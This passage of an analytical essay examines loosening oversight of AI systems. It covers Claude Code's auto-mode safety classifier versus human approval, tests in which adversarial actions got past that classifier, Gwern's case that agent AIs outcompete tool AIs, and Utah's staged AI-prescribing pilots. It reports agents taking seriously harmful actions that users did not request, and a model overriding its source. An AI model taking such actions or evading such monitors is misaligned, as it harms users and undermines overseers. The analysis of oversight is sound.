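The obvious claims to exempt would be those in which the model is confident. This can be worthwhile: if exempt claims are right 99% of the time and a wrong one cancels five right ones, 100 of them are worth as much as 94 right ones. But confidence can lead a model to override its source, as Claude Sonnet did with the altered population table. And if exempt claims need no tool record, an auditor has less evidence for checking whether they are still right 99% of the time.

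Developers might remove labels on unchecked claims for a different reason. The NASA researchers who tested PaperTrail trusted the model less when the tool labeled unsupported claims, but they edited about as much of the text as they did without the labels. A developer who tracked only trust and editing would see lower trust and no benefit. The lower trust may have been justified, but the developer couldn't tell that from either measure.

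### When a model takes over the approvals

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Instead of asking the user for approval, the software sends each tool call to a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar option, which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes as handing final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

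This looks like a clear case of loosening, since a model now approves what a person used to approve. But Anthropic's tests suggest that the change made the agent safer. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's:

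| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

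Rough arithmetic shows why people give up on such prompts. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds, a user spends about 14 hours on prompts for every dangerous command that comes up. At the testers' success rate, the user spends about 100 hours for every dangerous command they stop.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also sells the product, and its report on these tests doesn't give the rate at which auto mode blocked safe commands by mistake. An earlier Anthropic post puts that rate at about 0.4% in real use. At Gusto, one of the company's customers, about 10% of sessions included a block, but we don't know how many of those blocks were needed. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with harmful actions designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of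 them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Anthropic examined real-world sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

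Anthropic compared auto mode with the weakest kind of human approval. Users rejected 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of Claude's plans. Some may have preferred another approach, but they were evidently reading the plans. A designer could therefore ask people about a few important choices and leave the rest to software. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

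### Experienced users delegate more

An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

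Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether experienced users stepped in at the right moments. Experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, if cautious people tended to stop using the product.

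The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew steadily from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. They did not jump when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic also points to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

Human oversight was less common on complex tasks, where it was probably harder to exercise. Among developers who connect their own software to Claude, 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

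Users can delegate more work without checking less. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used Claude to rate each user's expertise in the task. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Sessions by users rated intermediate or higher ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

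Experts delegated more than novices in every kind of work, though other differences between the sessions account for part of the gap. After adjusting for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over four steps that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures. The expertise ratings also took account of what users asked Claude to verify. An accountant who delegates twelve actions and names the reconciliation rules that the result must satisfy has replaced one check with another, whereas a user who clicks "don't ask again" has removed a check without replacing it.

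### Gwern's case that competition favours fewer constraints

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the market will reward less cautious products. If it rewarded cautious ones instead, individual habits might matter less. The essay responds to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which supply information and leave all action to people, as a map program suggests a route but doesn't drive. Gwern expects "agent AIs", which act for themselves, to outcompete them for two reasons.

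The economic reason is that people slow things down. If a person's approval takes up a share f of the total time, removing it can speed up the process by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − f).

In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed. To go faster than that, the firm has to remove the person. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern writes that in chess played by teams of humans and computers, victories from about 2007 increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

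The other reason is that an agent should always be at least as intelligent as a tool, provided it can learn when not to act. An agent can do whatever a tool can by choosing to only answer questions, and it can do better when acting would help, for example by running an experiment or finding more informative data.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a gate. A model without one could withhold unsupported claims itself and release good claims that a gate would block. But this works only if the model withholds the right claims, and UtilityBench results suggest that strong models often fail to. A gate on released text also still lets the model choose its own queries and test its own guesses, which preserves most of the advantage that Gwern attributes to agents. The argument is much stronger against a rule that requires evidence for every reasoning step.

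The speed argument also depends on whether software or a person does the checking. Basu's software took under 15 milliseconds per reply. If a reply takes three seconds, removing the check makes the assistant about 0.5% faster, which few customers would notice. A competitor would save far more time by removing a person who takes a minute to approve each action.

Critics have replied to Gwern that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from training on fixed data, so a large passive model can do the difficult reasoning while a smaller agent carries out the actions. Another reply is that nobody has replaced spreadsheets with programs that act on their own, because users want a spreadsheet to act only when told to. Gwern also lists 2019 work in which Eric Drexler argues that collections of narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

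The spread of coding agents supports Gwern's economic prediction. According to Anthropic, team and business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), though early adopters may differ from other teams in ways that also raise output. Verified programming shows that constraints do not always make a system less capable. GPT-5.5 solved far more of the competition problems once it could try again with Dafny's error messages. Gwern's own argument that agents learn from the results of their actions helps explain this, because a strict checker supplies those results at once.

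Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. A gate that users barely notice would face less pressure.

### Making the gate less annoying

In the example where each wrong claim cancels out five right ones, users who notice a fifth of the errors will think the gate worthwhile if the number of right claims it withholds drops from 30 to below 9. A developer can therefore reduce the pressure to loosen a gate by recovering the missing answers, as Bronder's software did by fetching the missing table entry. The falling cost of computer-checked proofs also helps recover missing answers.

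A designer can also show withheld claims in a separate part of the screen, marked as unchecked. In the example, the gate withholds 39 claims, of which 30 are right. If readers believe all of them, they gain 30 and lose 45, which wipes out the gate's advantage of 15. If readers catch more than 3 of the 9 errors and still accept the right claims, the display does more good than harm. The experiments with confidence labels suggest that this is hard, although the prominent panel that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested had a large effect.

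A separate display also reduces the pressure to relax the gate, because users who want a guess can get one. If the developer checks a sample of the unchecked claims shown there every month, it will learn which kinds are reliable enough to release normally.

### Making developers pay for errors

Liability can give a developer a reason to care about errors that don't show up in satisfaction ratings. Its effect depends on what share of errors lead to a claim for damages. If one harmful answer in five leads to a claim, each payment has to be five times the harm for the developer to bear the full cost on average. Tool records make claims easier to prove, so a company that keeps good records may pay more than one that keeps none, unless the law requires both to keep them.

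Utah offers a test of how this works in medicine. Under written agreements, the state temporarily lets companies run AI services that its licensing laws would normally forbid. In January 2026 it agreed to let the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions with AI. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for mistakes. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

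A later agreement is clearer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, from disclaiming or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. A patient would still have to prove the harm and its cause, but couldn't lose the case because of a disclaimer in the terms of service.

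Professional bodies can push back too. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, a law firm's summary, reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day, 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state still went further with Nolla in October, but this time some board members helped develop that pilot.

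Federal law may set a firmer limit. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke notes that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. It is unclear whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device that needs federal review, or whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all.

### Utah's planned relaxation

Nolla's pilot began on October 5, 2026 and runs for a year. The AI analyses photographs of an adult's face along with medical information, then selects a treatment from a preapproved list. The list contains only skin treatments, and the system doesn't handle severe acne. The right treatment can't be deduced from any record, so the AI still makes a judgement, but the list limits the harm a bad judgement can do.

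ASCO AI in Oncology describes three stages of oversight:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Prescriptions already issued, in a daily review |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of issued prescriptions, every week |

The early stages may include too few patients to reveal rare errors. If a system makes a serious error in a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. Seeing no serious errors in 100 patients is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, and seeing none in 600 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.5%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, physicians would have about a 10% chance of seeing an error in the first stage and a 45% chance by the end of the second, even if they recognized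 every error.

Acne cream is a sensible place to accept that uncertainty because most errors will do little harm and patients can see whether their skin improves. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins and those who don't get the results they want move on to a clinician. The company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The same three stages would be much harder to defend for a drug whose rare side effects are fatal.

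Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. But Claude Code users also approved 97% of commands, and the testers approved most of the dangerous ones. If physicians see the AI's choice before making their own, high agreement could mean the AI is good or the physicians have stopped looking closely. The state could find out which by having some physicians choose a treatment first, or by adding a few recommendations known to be wrong.

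The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected to this kind of staged design in a letter about Utah's pilots because it makes human review periodic instead of continuous. If physicians review a weekly sample of 10% of 1,000 prescriptions, and 5 of the 1,000 contain a serious error, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those 5 is 41%. By the time anyone finds an error, the patient will have started the treatment.

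The Doctronic pilot has a similar plan. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then reviewers sample about 10% at random. Counting by class is a good idea because a system that handles blood pressure drugs well may still make mistakes with antidepressants.

About three months in, that pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorizes every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements between the AI and clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The office had no solid evidence of benefits yet and wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

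### What records would justify a looser rule?

Evidence justifies a change only if a bad result could have stopped it. Users who let Claude Code run any Python program usually had no such test, so they loosened the rule for convenience, even if nothing went wrong afterwards. Anthropic measured dangerous commands before changing the default, and a poor score would have been a strong reason not to go ahead. But the company also wanted to interrupt users less. To work out the net benefit, outsiders would need to know how often dangerous commands come up in ordinary work and how much time users lose to each wrongly blocked command.

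To judge a looser gate for claims, an auditor would need to see the old and new rules, who approved the change, and what error rate the developer agreed in advance to accept. Utah's agreement with Nolla requires part of this, since any change to the company's plan needs written approval signed by all parties. The auditor would also need a random sample of claims that the old gate withheld, checked by someone who doesn't know the gate's decision. The auditor could then estimate how many correct and incorrect claims the new rule would let through.

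Routine reports may miss some errors. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports cover things like the number of patients and any outcomes observed. Those outcomes wouldn't include an error that neither the patient nor a physician noticed. However, the agreement lets the company share anonymized data with outside auditors, whose statistical checks could reveal more.

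Such evidence takes longer to collect than complaints. Suppose a looser rule raises the error rate from 1% to 2%. The developer would have to check about 2,300 answers under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. At ten minutes per answer, checking both sets would take roughly 770 hours. Detecting a drop in unanswered questions from 39% to 30% would take about 430 questions under each rule, and software could count the unanswered ones in seconds.
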